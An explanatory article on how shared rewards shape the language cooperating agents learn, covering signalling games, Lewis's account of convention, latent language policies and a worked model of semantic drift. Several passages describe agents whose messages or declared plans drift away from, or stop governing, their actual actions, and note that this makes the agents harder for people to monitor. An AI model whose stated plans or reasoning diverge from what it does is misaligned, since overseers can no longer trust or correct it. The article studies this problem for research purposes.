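# How shared goals shape the language that cooperating agents learn

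## What does it mean for two agents to learn a language from a shared goal?

When artificial agents cooperate on a task, one of them often knows something that another needs. Designers can give them a channel for messages, leave the meaning of those messages partly or wholly open, and score the agents on whether the task succeeds. After enough practice, the messages carry information, and the agents have a working language or something close to one. The language they learn depends on the goal they share. Philosophers asked a version of this question about human words long before anyone could test it on neural networks, and research on machines still uses their examples.

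A very small example is a game with two shapes and two buttons, which Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, use as the starting point of their analysis. One player, the *instructor*, sees a triangle or a square. The other, the *executor*, cannot see the shape and has a red button and a blue button. Red is right for a triangle and blue for a square. The instructor sends one of two messages, and the executor picks a button knowing only which message arrived. Both then get the same score, one point if the button was right and nothing if it was wrong. That single number is their *shared reward*. Sending a message costs nothing, and no message earns anything by itself. Game theorists call this a *signalling game*. (Many papers say speaker or sender for the instructor, and listener, receiver or follower for the executor.)

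### Learning from a score

Each player follows a *policy*, a probability distribution over the choices open to it in a given situation. The instructor's policy, written $I(m \mid o)$, gives the probability of sending message $m$ after observing shape $o$. The executor's policy, $E(a \mid m)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$, here a press of one of the buttons, on receiving $m$. If $p(o)$ is the probability that shape $o$ comes up and $R(o,a)$ is the reward for answering it with button $a$, the average score over very many rounds is the *expected reward*:

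$$\sum_{o,\,m,\,a} p(o)\, I(m \mid o)\, E(a \mid m)\, R(o,a)$$

The sum runs over every combination of shape, message and button. Suppose the shapes come up equally often and the messages are two meaningless tokens, A and B. The instructor sends A for a triangle and B for a square 80% of the time, and swaps them otherwise. The executor presses red for A and blue for B 90% of the time, and swaps them otherwise. On a triangle, the pair succeeds if the instructor sends A and the executor presses red (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if they make two mistakes that cancel, with the instructor sending B and the executor pressing red (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). The square works out the same, so the expected reward is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The message appears in both policies but not in the reward, which depends only on the shape and the button.

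Training adjusts the two policies to raise this average. In a game this small, one can calculate the adjustment exactly. Larger tasks have too many combinations, so researchers use *policy gradient* methods, which estimate the direction of improvement from samples of play. The agents play a round, choosing at random according to their current policies. If the round went well, the training algorithm makes the agents' choices slightly more probable, and if it went badly, slightly less. This repeats many thousands of times.

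*Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes a cruder version of this method that uses only urns and coloured balls. In the button example, the instructor has one urn for triangles and one for squares, each holding A-balls and B-balls. The executor has one urn for each message, each holding red and blue balls. The instructor draws a ball from the urn for the shape it sees and sends the message on the ball. The executor then draws from the urn for that message and presses the button of the colour drawn. If they succeed, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn. Neither player needs to know what the other is doing, or even that there is another player.

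Both methods give the agents little information to learn from. If the shape was a triangle, the message was A and the executor pressed blue, the pair scores nothing, and the score doesn't show which agent should change. In supervised learning, by contrast, the learner sees the correct output and moves towards it. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) add in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, that when messages consist of discrete symbols and reward is the only feedback, each agent in effect treats the other agent as part of its environment, with no access to the other's internal workings.

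### Codes that work and codes that fail

A pair's *code* is the mapping it settles on from situations to messages and from messages to actions. Leaving random choices aside, the two-button game has sixteen possible codes, because the instructor has four possible plans (A for triangle and B for square, the reverse, always A, always B) and the executor also has four. Two of these codes always lead to the right button, two always lead to the wrong one, and the other twelve are right half the time.

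The two perfect codes are *signalling systems*, meaning that every state has its own signal and every signal leads to the right action. In one, A goes with triangles and red, and in the other, A goes with squares and blue.

Most of the mediocre codes involve *pooling*, which means using the same signal for several states. An instructor that always sends A leaves the executor to guess. Pooling can be hard to escape because the agents may have to change together to do better. If the instructor always sends A and the executor always presses red, the instructor gains nothing by starting to distinguish the shapes, because the executor ignores the signal. The executor gains nothing by starting to pay attention either, because the signal never varies.

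Skyrms draws a useful point from codes like the two that always fail. The instructor sends one message for triangles and another for squares, and the executor responds to each message the same way every time. An outsider who knew the code could always tell the shape from the message. By any measure of the quantity of information, these messages carry as much as those of a signalling system, yet the pair scores zero. To succeed, the pair needs more than informative messages, because the executor's way of responding must also fit the instructor's way of sending.

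### Meaning without an agreement

Nothing in the game favours one signalling system over the other. Skyrms observes that swapping A and B in both policies leaves the payoffs unchanged, and in his view this symmetry makes the meaning of signals in such games purely conventional.

That words have their meanings by convention sounds like a platitude, and in the twentieth century it ran into trouble. Conventions look like agreements, and nobody remembers agreeing to call a cow a cow. The first agreement would also have needed a language for the negotiations. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea of a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders", and W. V. Quine and Morton White concluded that talk of linguistic convention explained very little. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), set out to answer them. (He is not the Lewis who co-wrote the two-button paper.)

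Lewis starts from *coordination problems*, situations in which people's interests mostly coincide, each person's best choice depends on what the others do, and there is more than one good way to match their choices. In one of his examples, local telephone calls in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to go dead after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents soon formed a habit in which the original caller rang back and the other person waited, though the reverse would have worked nearly as well. Newcomers heard about the habit or picked it up, and it lasted a decade or so, until the cut-offs stopped.

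His first definition generalises this. A regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a *convention* if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and conforming together solves it. Past conformity gives people reason to expect more of it, and that expectation gives each of them a reason to conform, so the convention continues without anyone decreeing it.

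Signalling follows the same pattern. In Lewis's example, a sexton hangs no lantern, one or two in a belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the redcoats are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. The two-button game is the same problem with two states instead of three, and either of its signalling systems could serve as a convention.

*Convention* is more than half a century old, but a recent note, *Convention for One* (2026), still calls its account arguably the received view in philosophy. Nearly every clause of that account has drawn objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) reviews. Two of these objections are relevant to machines.

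Philosophers disagree about how much thought a convention requires. Lewis's full definition requires common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone conforms, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Tyler Burge thought this required too much self-understanding. Ruth Millikan went further and defined conventions as patterns that people reproduce largely because of precedent, with no essential role for reasoning. A pair of small neural networks probably doesn't have expectations in Lewis's sense, let alone expectations about expectations. The networks could still share a convention on Millikan's account, or on that of Skyrms, who holds that processes like learning and evolution can create conventions without any reasoning about them.

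The other objection concerns arbitrariness. For Lewis, a regularity is a convention only if some alternative could have served instead. Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor have argued that arbitrariness is a matter of degree, since one solution may be far more likely to emerge than another even when both would work. In the two-button game, neither signalling system has an advantage. In richer tasks, some codes are easier to learn or earn slightly more reward, so a code can be conventional and still depend a good deal on the task.

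Lewis holds that a population first arrives at a convention by chance, by agreement, or because one option stands out. Thomas Schelling, whose work on coordination Lewis built on, had asked people to name a time and place for meeting a friend in New York without consulting each other, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Skyrms argues that signalling can arise without an option that stands out. In a model with no built-in favourite, the players' small initial leanings decide which signalling system the population adopts.

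### Inventing a code or keeping one

Those initial leanings are where the research on artificial agents divides.

In one line of work the agents begin with no language at all. Their symbols, like the tokens A and B, have no prior meaning or rules of use, and acquire meaning only through play. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, define their subject as communication that develops among artificial agents through interaction, without explicit programming. They review 181 publications and trace the field back to Lewis's signalling game. Researchers are interested partly because such experiments may help explain how human language began, and partly because agents that can work out their own signals might coordinate better. In either case they want to know whether a code appears and what it is like, and any signalling system counts as a success. However, an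 invented code is opaque to people, and Lazaridou and Baroni compare deciphering one to linguistic fieldwork among aliens.

In the other line of work, the agents begin with a human language and then train for success. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the usual two stages, in which agents first learn to produce natural language word by word from a body of text, then train through interaction to raise a task score. Jacob and colleagues study a version called a *latent language policy*, in which the instructor writes commands in ordinary words and the executor, having learned from human examples, turns them into actions. The attraction is that people can follow what the agents are doing and could in principle take over either role.

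If we replace A with "push red" and B with "push blue" in the two-button game, the two signalling systems become very unequal to an English speaker. In one, the executor presses red when it reads "push red". In the other, it presses blue, and the instructor has adapted by writing "push red" whenever it sees a square. The reward function is the same, and both codes still earn a perfect score.

Lewis's account helps to explain why a human language can drift in this setting. "Red" keeps its meaning among English speakers because nearly everyone would misunderstand a speaker who used it for blue. But Lewis also notes that a convention can hold in a population of just two people, and two agents that train only with each other are such a population. They start out with the English convention, and after that their score depends only on how well they coordinate with each other.

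### When words stop meaning what they say

Jacob and colleagues also work with MiniRTS, a strategy game in which written orders direct an army. Suppose the instructor sends "create spearman" and the executor produces a swordsman. This is just an error if it happens once, but if training has made it a habit and the instructor has come to rely on it, the pair has undergone *semantic drift*, meaning that it now uses messages against their original human meaning. The mutual adjustment that causes this is called *co-adaptation*. Drift is simple to test for in the two-button game. The executor begins training more likely than not to press red on "push red", so the meaning of that message has drifted if the executor ends up more likely to press blue.

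Linguists first used the term for changes in the meanings of human words, as when a specific word becomes general or the name of a part comes to stand for the whole. These changes happen slowly and across a whole community. In machine learning, the term has a looser sense and covers any use of messages that conflicts with what people mean by them.

*Language drift* is a broader term still, which *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) applies to any divergence of the agents' messages from human language. The most basic type is structural drift, in which the grammar breaks down, as in the order "create create spearman spearman". Meaning can also shift while the grammar stays correct, as in the swordsman example. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a subtler type, pragmatic drift, in which the words keep their dictionary sense but the agents read more into them than a person would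 in the same context. For example, an executor might take "create spearman" to imply "and send him to attack at once".

The grammatical sort is probably the least dangerous, because a reader notices it, whereas a well-formed sentence with the wrong meaning is easy to miss. Confining the instructor to a fixed list of correct English commands would keep the messages grammatical, but the executor could still respond to them in ways that don't match their English meaning.

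Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connect the problem to the reward. A plain success score is non-linguistic, so it doesn't measure whether the agents used words properly. The same concern now extends to large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use "language drift" for the strange prose that this reasoning can turn into, and warn that it makes the models harder to monitor.

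Jacob and colleagues value latent language policies partly because the messages are meant to provide an interpretable interface between planning and control. A person watching the game can read the orders, predict what the army will do and step in if the plan looks bad. This works only if the orders keep their ordinary meanings. If the pair's language has drifted, an observer who reads "create spearman" will wrongly expect spearmen, and a human who took over as instructor would get the wrong troops. The shared reward need not fall when this happens, so anyone who wants to know whether the words have kept their meanings has to check them against the actions separately.

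## How does a latent language policy turn a goal into instructions and actions?

The two-button game ends after one message and one press. A strategy game or a household chore can take hundreds of actions, and a score given only at the end provides little guidance about any of them. A latent language policy breaks such a task into a series of written instructions, each covering the next few steps.

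### Two policies with a sentence between them

In the general definition that Jacob and colleagues give, the instructor's policy is still $I(m \mid o)$, as in the button game. The executor's becomes $E(a \mid m, o)$, because the executor now sees the situation as well as the message. It usually has to, since nobody can carry out "attack the tower" without looking for the tower. The agent acts by drawing a message from $I$ and then an action from $E$. Adding up every message that could have led to an action gives the behaviour of the pair as a whole:

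$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{m} I(m \mid o)\, E(a \mid m, o)$$

Suppose enemy cavalry are approaching. The instructor writes "build a spearman" with probability 0.7 and "attack" with probability 0.3. The executor trains a spearman 90% of the time when it reads "build a spearman" and 10% of the time when it reads "attack". The pair then trains a spearman with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Someone who watched only the army could estimate this probability but couldn't tell how the two policies produced it. The instruction is a latent variable, meaning that it comes between the inputs and outputs and is part of neither. When the instruction can be any sentence, the sum has too many terms to compute, so the agent samples one instruction and acts on it.

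### Why the middle step uses words

Instead of a sentence, the middle step could be a manoeuvre from a fixed menu, but drawing up the menu takes expert knowledge of the task and limits the agent to what its designers thought of. The agent could also learn its own manoeuvres from the final score, but Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) warn in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* that the hierarchy may then collapse, with a single manoeuvre used for the whole task.

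Because words combine, an executor that has learned to move catapults and to attack towers has a fair chance of following "send a catapult to attack the northern tower" even if nobody gave it that order in training. If each order were an arbitrary code number, the executor would have to learn each one separately. Words also let people read the orders and step in.

These benefits depend on the words keeping their human meanings, and the reward can't supply those meanings, since both signalling systems in the button game score equally well. The agents therefore need some evidence of what people mean. Usually it comes from recordings in which one person gives an order and another carries it out, and the agents learn by *behaviour cloning*, which means training an agent to copy recorded human choices. Because each recording includes the message, the training objective splits into two parts:

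$$\max_{I,\,E} \; \sum_{o,\,m,\,a} \big[\log I(m \mid o) + \log E(a \mid m, o)\big]$$

The instructor learns to predict the order that the human gave, and the executor learns to predict what the human did in response. Neither learns from the other, so they cannot develop private habits together. But cloning limits the executor to the skill of the people it copies, who may not have played very well, and this is the main reason to continue training with the reward.

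### Searching for a sentence

The idea goes back to *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017), which was mainly about learning a new task from a handful of examples rather than about two agents. The paper proposed searching for a sentence that describes the task instead of adjusting a large set of model parameters. Its *interpretation model* trains on tasks that come with human descriptions, and learns to turn a description and an input into an output. For a new task without a description, a second network proposes candidate sentences. The system tests each one with the interpretation model and keeps the one that fits the examples best.

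In one test the system saw four images that shared some feature, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to judge whether a fifth image shared it too. It was right 70% of the time, against 64% for the best comparison model that did not first choose a sentence describing the feature (guessing gives 50%). In a string-editing test the gap was wider, at 76% to 62%. But in the image test the chosen sentences rarely matched the true descriptions, and when Andreas and colleagues supplied the true description, accuracy rose to 78%. So a sentence could help the system without describing the task accurately, even before any training on reward.

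Their third test comes closest to a latent language policy. In each task, treasure lay at a fixed offset from a landmark on a map, and the agent knew neither the landmark nor the offset. It earned a reward only if it dug in the right place. The interpretation model first learned from 250 tasks with human directions and expert demonstrations. For each of 50 new tasks, the system drew 100 directions from its proposal network, tried each one ten times, and kept the one with the highest average reward.

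An agent that explores by making random moves mostly wanders about. An agent that explores by trying random directions goes somewhere sensible each time, even when it's the wrong place. As soon as the system settled on a direction, its reward overtook that of a comparison agent that represented each task by a learned list of numbers. Fine-tuning on the reward then raised it further. (During that last step nothing required the agent's behaviour to go on matching the direction it had chosen.)

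The treasure hunter used trial and error to choose one sentence for the whole task. For a longer game, an agent needs an instructor that reads the current state and updates its instructions to match.

### MiniRTS

Hu and colleagues built such an agent for their version of MiniRTS, the strategy game used as an example in the previous section. Each player starts with a town hall and three peasants on a 32-by-32 grid, most of which is hidden until a unit explores it. Peasants mine minerals and construct buildings, which produce troops. Swordsmen are effective against spearmen, spearmen against cavalry, and cavalry against swordsmen. Only archers and guard towers can hit a dragon, and catapults are effective against buildings. A player wins by destroying the opponent's town hall. Success depends heavily on finding out what the opponent is building and producing units that counter it, and a person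 can express such a decision as a short instruction.

To collect data, Hu and colleagues had pairs of people play against scripted opponents. One person could only type orders, and the other controlled the units. Both saw the same map, so the instructor had no private information, unlike in the button game.

The rules also helped keep the executor's actions consistent with the instructions. The human executor was supposed to carry out the current order, not to win, and the instructor could send a warning if the executor strayed from it. Automatic checks compared newcomers' actions with their orders (an order to build a barracks should lead to a barracks), and anyone who kept failing had to leave. The resulting dataset has 5,392 games and 76,045 pairs of instruction and execution. An average game lasted 16 minutes and had 14 orders, each leading to about seven low-level actions. People typed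 "Attack." 527 times, but 50,669 of the orders were unique, among them "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

The instructor model first decides whether to issue a new order or keep the last one. If it issues a new one, the best version of the model scores the 500 most common sentences in the data based on the state of the game and picks from those. Jacob and colleagues kept this fixed list in their experiments to isolate changes in meaning.

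For each unit on its side, the executor chooses one of seven action types (idle, continue, gather, attack, train a unit, build a building, or move) and then a target, such as a place on the map or an enemy. Since the choices multiply across units, there can be as many as $10^{24}$ combinations in a single turn. The executor uses the five most recent instructions, because a peasant may still be following an earlier one to keep scouting.

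Hu and colleagues compared this two-part agent with one that learned to copy the human actions directly, without instructions. They also varied how the executor processed a sentence. Every agent in the table played against the action-copying agent, so the top row shows that agent playing against itself.

| How the executor reads instructions | Won (%) | Lost (%) | Drew (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2 | 40.7 | 18.1 |
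| Each sentence as a single unanalysed label | 49.6 | 37.9 | 12.5 |
| Words, ignoring their order | 54.2 | 33.9 | 11.9 |
| Words in order | 57.9 | 30.5 | 11.7 |

Using instructions as an intermediate step helped even when the executor treated each one as an unanalysed label, and it helped more when the executor read the words. Accounting for word order helped slightly more, presumably because only word order distinguishes "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon". The best instructor won 47.8% of its games when it had 50 sentences to choose from and 57.9% when it had 500. An instructor that treated sentences as unanalysed labels did worse with 500 than with 250, probably because it saw too few examples of each. When Hu and colleagues let the executor see only the current instruction, the best agent's win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%.

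These win rates measure play against another imitator, so they show that going through language improves imitation, but not that the agent plays well. Some of the weaker combinations barely beat the baseline. When Hu and colleagues watched the games, they saw that the instructor sometimes ordered attacks with units it didn't have, and that the executor sometimes acted without any instruction. They attributed the executor's behavior partly to human players who had done the same, and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions. They left reinforcement learning for later work, and Jacob and colleagues took it up.

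### Language models that write their own subgoals

A pretrained language model has already learned much about how people use words, so it can start without special recordings. This has made the two-step design common among language-model agents, and a single model often fills both roles.

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) have one model write three things at every turn: whether to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. Asked to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, an agent without subgoals may head for the cabinet before picking up the cup, while an agent with subgoals can commit to finding the cup, then cleaning it, then putting it away. The training algorithm scores each subgoal by the reward from all the turns in which the agent pursued it, and each action by whether it did better than expected under the current subgoal.

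Starting from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method reached 97.4% success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 83.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for the best earlier method. Using an even smaller model on ALFWorld, Peng and colleagues then checked how much of the gain came from writing subgoals down alone. Without training, writing subgoals lowered success from 8.3% to 2.9%. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it raised success from 68.2% to 81.3%, but with GRPO, another such algorithm, it made almost no difference. The full method reached 95.3%.

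The reward in *HiPER* depends only on the outcome, and nobody supervised the subgoals. Peng and colleagues still describe the subgoals as meaningful, based on sample runs and on how the model switched between them. It switched often at first, then less erratically as it learned to keep one subgoal for several turns. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than a direct comparison of each subgoal with the actions that followed.

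Other designers have added a reward for following the plan. In *PilotRL*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), one model writes a complete plan, carries it out, and revises the remaining steps after each observation. In the first stage of training, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplies the plans. The agent earns two points for following a plan fully, one for following it partially and none for ignoring it, plus points for format and success. In the second stage, the agent practises writing plans. The third stage drops the rewards for compliance and plan quality and keeps only those for format and success.

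The plan-quality score dipped at the start of that last stage and then recovered. Lu and colleagues suspect that the planner was adjusting to what the executor could do. Some adjustment is desirable, since the executor has to be able to carry out the plan, but co-adaptation also begins this way. DeepSeek-V3 still rated the plans highly afterwards, so they had probably not turned into a private code.

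Lu and colleagues also found that using separate models for planning and execution scored 5.63% lower than using a single model for both. They attribute the gap to sharing one model, but the separate models also skipped the final stage of joint practice, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

The two roles can also learn in turns. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) uses different models for a planner and an executor that answer questions by searching for information. Qiao, Meng and colleagues argue that an executor fails to interpret and follow plans properly without training for the task. They therefore freeze the planner and train the executor on its plans, then freeze the executor and train the planner. Each model trains with a partner that doesn't change, which limits how far their wording can drift.

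Most of the reward in both stages is for a correct answer, and no part of it measures whether the plan was followed. The system averaged 53.6% on seven sets of questions about images, 5.5 points above the best earlier method of its type. But it also stores and reuses past searches, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of training in turns.

### Robots with a planner above the motor policy

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Many recent systems place a planner above it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the combined policy as the product of a high-level policy, which produces an intermediate $z$, and a low-level policy, which turns $z$ into movement. If $z$ is a sentence, this product is one term of the sum that defines a latent language policy. But $z$ can also be a path across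 the image, a picture of the goal or a motion command. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), designers currently favour language because it suits the vision-language models they build on. In its example, a user asks the Hi Robot system for a sandwich, and the planner tells the executor to open the bread bag and then to pick up two slices.

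These robots differ in how much the motor policy can see besides the planner's message. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the planner's current subtask replaces the user's request as the language command, so the motor policy works from the subtask, the camera images and the position of the robot's body. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) also gives the motor policy the user's original request. It trains the planner and the motor policy separately on human-written instructions, much like the cloned agent in MiniRTS, and the planner's sentences replace the human ones when the robot is in use. Seeing the original request should make the motor policy more robust to the planner's mistakes, and it also reduces the policy's need for the planner's message.

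### When the executor ignores the plan

Semantic drift changes what a message does. A message can also end up doing nothing, and the definition of a latent language policy shows how. If the executor behaves the same way whatever it reads, then $E(a \mid m, o)$ is just $E(a \mid o)$. The instructor's probabilities add up to one, so the sum reduces to

$$\pi(a \mid o) = E(a \mid o)$$

and the instructor has dropped out. It could write anything without affecting the reward, which also means that the reward can no longer teach it to write better. The executor in the button game could not succeed this way because it never saw the shape. An executor that sees the whole situation often can.

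Xie, Ma and colleagues tested for this directly in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (September 2026). They adapted a robot model, π0.5, so that a planner produced a list of waypoints and a separate network moved the arm from one to the next. Each waypoint consists of a target position, a gripper setting and a duration, so the plans are not in words. The researchers then replaced each target position with the arm's current position, so that the plan was to stay in place, and kept the images, the instruction and the random noise fixed. This changed the arm's movements only 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise did. Swapping the camera image changed them 281% as much as redrawing the noise, and swapping the instruction 158% as much.

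The robot also succeeded just as often without its targets, on 91.0% of attempts at a set of longer simulated tasks. Xie and colleagues explain that the executor could see the images and the instruction, and nothing in the training objective forced it to use the waypoint. The executor is most likely to ignore the waypoint when each situation in the training data comes with only one target, because it can then work out the target for itself.

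When Xie and colleagues passed the target to every layer of the network, the executor relied heavily on it, but success with the intact plan fell to 15%. Erasing the target changed the movements by 348% of the noise yardstick. In the training data, the distance to the target almost exactly equals the sum of the movements the executor is learning to produce, so the network could fit the data by copying the target and largely stop using the camera.

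Xie and colleagues eventually restricted the extra route to the early, rough part of generating a movement. During training, they also blurred the targets with noise and sometimes removed them. Success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 points, so the executor was using the plan while still responding to what it saw. They trained each version only once and tested a single architecture, which they had adapted for the experiment. Their result shows that a planner can have almost no effect on a robot's actions, but not how often this happens in other robots.

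Language-model agents can disregard written plans too, though less completely. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gave software agents a bug-fixing plan that omitted the step of reproducing the bug. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway, since they usually work that way. They did so less often than when they had no plan, so the plan had some influence. DeepSeek models skipped the step almost every time.

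An executor that ignores messages can look the same from outside as one whose code has drifted from English, because in both cases the words don't match the actions while the score stays high. Replacing the message distinguishes them, because only the executor with the drifted code will change its behaviour, though not in the way an English speaker would expect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots that write out their reasoning, between actions that the model generates through the text and actions that it generates alongside it. Finding out which is happening requires controlled interventions on the text, which are generally impractical to use as a training objective.

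Where nobody can intervene, a judge can at least compare the plan with the record of what the agent did. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, scoring from zero to three, and instructs it not to count a step as done just because the task succeeded.

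## Why does a shared reward leave the meaning of messages open?

Comparing a plan with the actions that followed can show that the plan's words have lost their meaning. The two-button game helps explain why training allows this because it is small enough to solve exactly.

### Counting the perfect codes

Suppose a game has $K$ states, $K$ signals and $K$ actions, with one right action for each state. In a perfect code, the instructor uses a different signal for each state, and the executor responds to each signal with the right action for that state. The instructor can choose any of the $K$ signals for one state, any of the remaining $K-1$ for another, and so on, so there are $K! = K \times (K-1) \times \dots \times 1$ perfect codes. Two states give the two signalling systems of the button game, three give 6 (out of 729 possible codes), and ten give 3,628,800. If the signals are words and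 each word names one of the actions, human usage is one of these perfect codes and earns the same reward as the others.

The symmetry between A and B in the button game extends to any number of signals and to any pair of policies, good or bad. If both agents shuffle the signals in the same way, so that each signal $m$ takes over the role of another signal $\sigma(m)$, the expected reward becomes

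$$\sum_{o,\,m,\,a} p(o)\, I(\sigma(m) \mid o)\, E(a \mid \sigma(m))\, R(o,a)$$

Because $\sigma(m)$ runs through all the signals as $m$ does, this sum has the same terms as the old one in a different order. The gradient has the same symmetry, so a shuffled pair takes the same learning steps as the original pair, with the signals shuffled. Training on the reward alone therefore does not push the agents towards English.

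Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes reinforcement learning in such games as breaking the symmetry between signals that are arbitrary at first. Agents that have learned from human examples begin with the symmetry already broken in favour of English, so the practical question is when that head start is enough. (The symmetry is exact only for policies that treat all signals alike, as urns do and neural networks may not.)

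### A version with two numbers

Jacob and colleagues answer this question for agents that each have only one adjustable number. The instructor's number, $\theta_I$, is the probability that the instructor gives the English instruction, "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The executor's number, $\theta_E$, is the probability that the executor presses the button named in the message. The pair speaks English if both numbers are 1 and uses the swapped code if both are 0.

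Whichever shape comes up, the pair succeeds if both agents follow English or both go against it, so the expected reward is

$$J = \theta_I\,\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

With $\theta_I = 0.8$ and $\theta_E = 0.9$ this gives 0.74, as in the earlier example. Jacob and colleagues print the expression with an extra factor of ½. The factor only rescales time, since it halves every slope and learning then takes twice as long to reach the same place. With the factor included, the slopes are

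$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = \theta_I - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Whether an agent gains by moving towards English depends only on the other agent's habits. The instructor gains by moving towards English if the executor leans that way. But if the instructor leans away from English, the executor gains by giving it up, however well it understood English at first.

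Real training takes steps of some finite size, and the exact path depends on the size. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by studying the *gradient flow*, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the two numbers change continuously, at rates equal to their slopes. The resulting equations are easy to solve by adding and subtracting them. Write $S = \theta_I + \theta_E - 1$ for the lean that the agents have in common and $D = \theta_E - \theta_I$ for the disagreement between them. Then

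$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -D$$

so $S$ grows as $e^t$ and $D$ shrinks as $e^{-t}$. Putting the two back together gives

$$\theta_E(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_0 e^{t} + D_0 e^{-t}\right), \qquad \theta_I(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_0 e^{t} - D_0 e^{-t}\right)$$

where $S_0$ and $D_0$ are the starting values. The disagreement dies away and the common lean takes over, so the sign of $S_0$ decides the outcome. If the two starting probabilities add up to more than 1, both agents move to English. If they add up to less than 1, both move to the swapped code. This second case is Proposition 1 of Jacob and colleagues: whenever $\theta_I + \theta_E < 1$ at the start, joint training (updating both agents together on the shared reward) ends in semantic drift, with $\theta_E = 0$.

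The formulas hold only until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. Jacob and colleagues check that this limit doesn't change the result. For example, once the instructor's probability is stuck at 0, the executor's slope stays at −½, so the executor's probability goes to 0 as well. If the two starting probabilities add up to exactly 1, both agents move toward choosing at random, where every slope is zero, but the slightest disturbance sends the probabilities both to 0 or both to 1.

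### An executor that starts out right

Suppose the executor begins with a fair grasp of English, $\theta_E = 0.7$, and the instructor begins by misusing the words most of the time, $\theta_I = 0.2$. The sum is 0.9, so the pair will drift. Here $S_0 = -0.1$ and $D_0 = 0.5$, which gives

$$\theta_E(t) = 0.5 - 0.05\,e^{t} + 0.25\,e^{-t}$$

The executor crosses ½, and so goes over to the wrong reading, when $e^{2t} = 5$, at about $t = 0.8$.

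| Time | Instructor follows English ($\theta_I$) | Executor follows English ($\theta_E$) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The reward column leaves out the extra ½, so that a perfect code scores 1.)

For the first part of training, the instructor learns English from the executor, while the executor unlearns it faster. After the crossing, the instructor starts to unlearn English too. Someone watching only the score would see the expected reward rise without a setback from below chance to perfect.

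The instructor prevails because it starts 0.3 away from random choice, while the executor starts only 0.2 away in the opposite direction. Whenever the two agents have opposite preferences, the one with the weaker preference adopts the other's.

Jacob and colleagues don't estimate how common such starts are, but a short calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the executor's starting value is equally likely to be anywhere between ½ and 1, and the instructor's anywhere between 0 and 1. An executor that starts at $\theta_E$ drifts if the instructor starts below $1 - \theta_E$, which happens with probability $1 - \theta_E$. This probability averages ¼ over the executor's range, so a quarter of the pairs drift even though every executor starts on the right side. The probability falls linearly as the executor's starting value rises, so an executor that starts at 0.9 drifts in a tenth of cases.

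The model's prediction depends heavily on what it assumes about the instructor. Jacob and colleagues observe that latent language policies usually get their grounding in human language from pretraining the executor, and an instructor without such grounding could initially favor either meaning. If both agents have learned from human examples and both start above ½, the sum is above 1 and the model predicts no drift. Larger systems have many words whose meanings can shift one at a time, so a good start presumably helps there but doesn't guarantee that meanings stay fixed.

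Learning speed matters as well. Jacob and colleagues let both agents learn equally fast. If the instructor learns $r$ times as fast as the executor, the same algebra shows that the pair drifts when

$$(\theta_I - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \sqrt{r}\,(\theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}) < 0$$

In the worked example, English survives if $r$ is above 2.25. If the executor is frozen, the instructor must learn English from it. If the instructor is frozen instead, the executor goes from 0.7 to 0. Slowing an agent's learning gives its habits more influence over the code the pair settles on.

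### Codes that are neither English nor perfect

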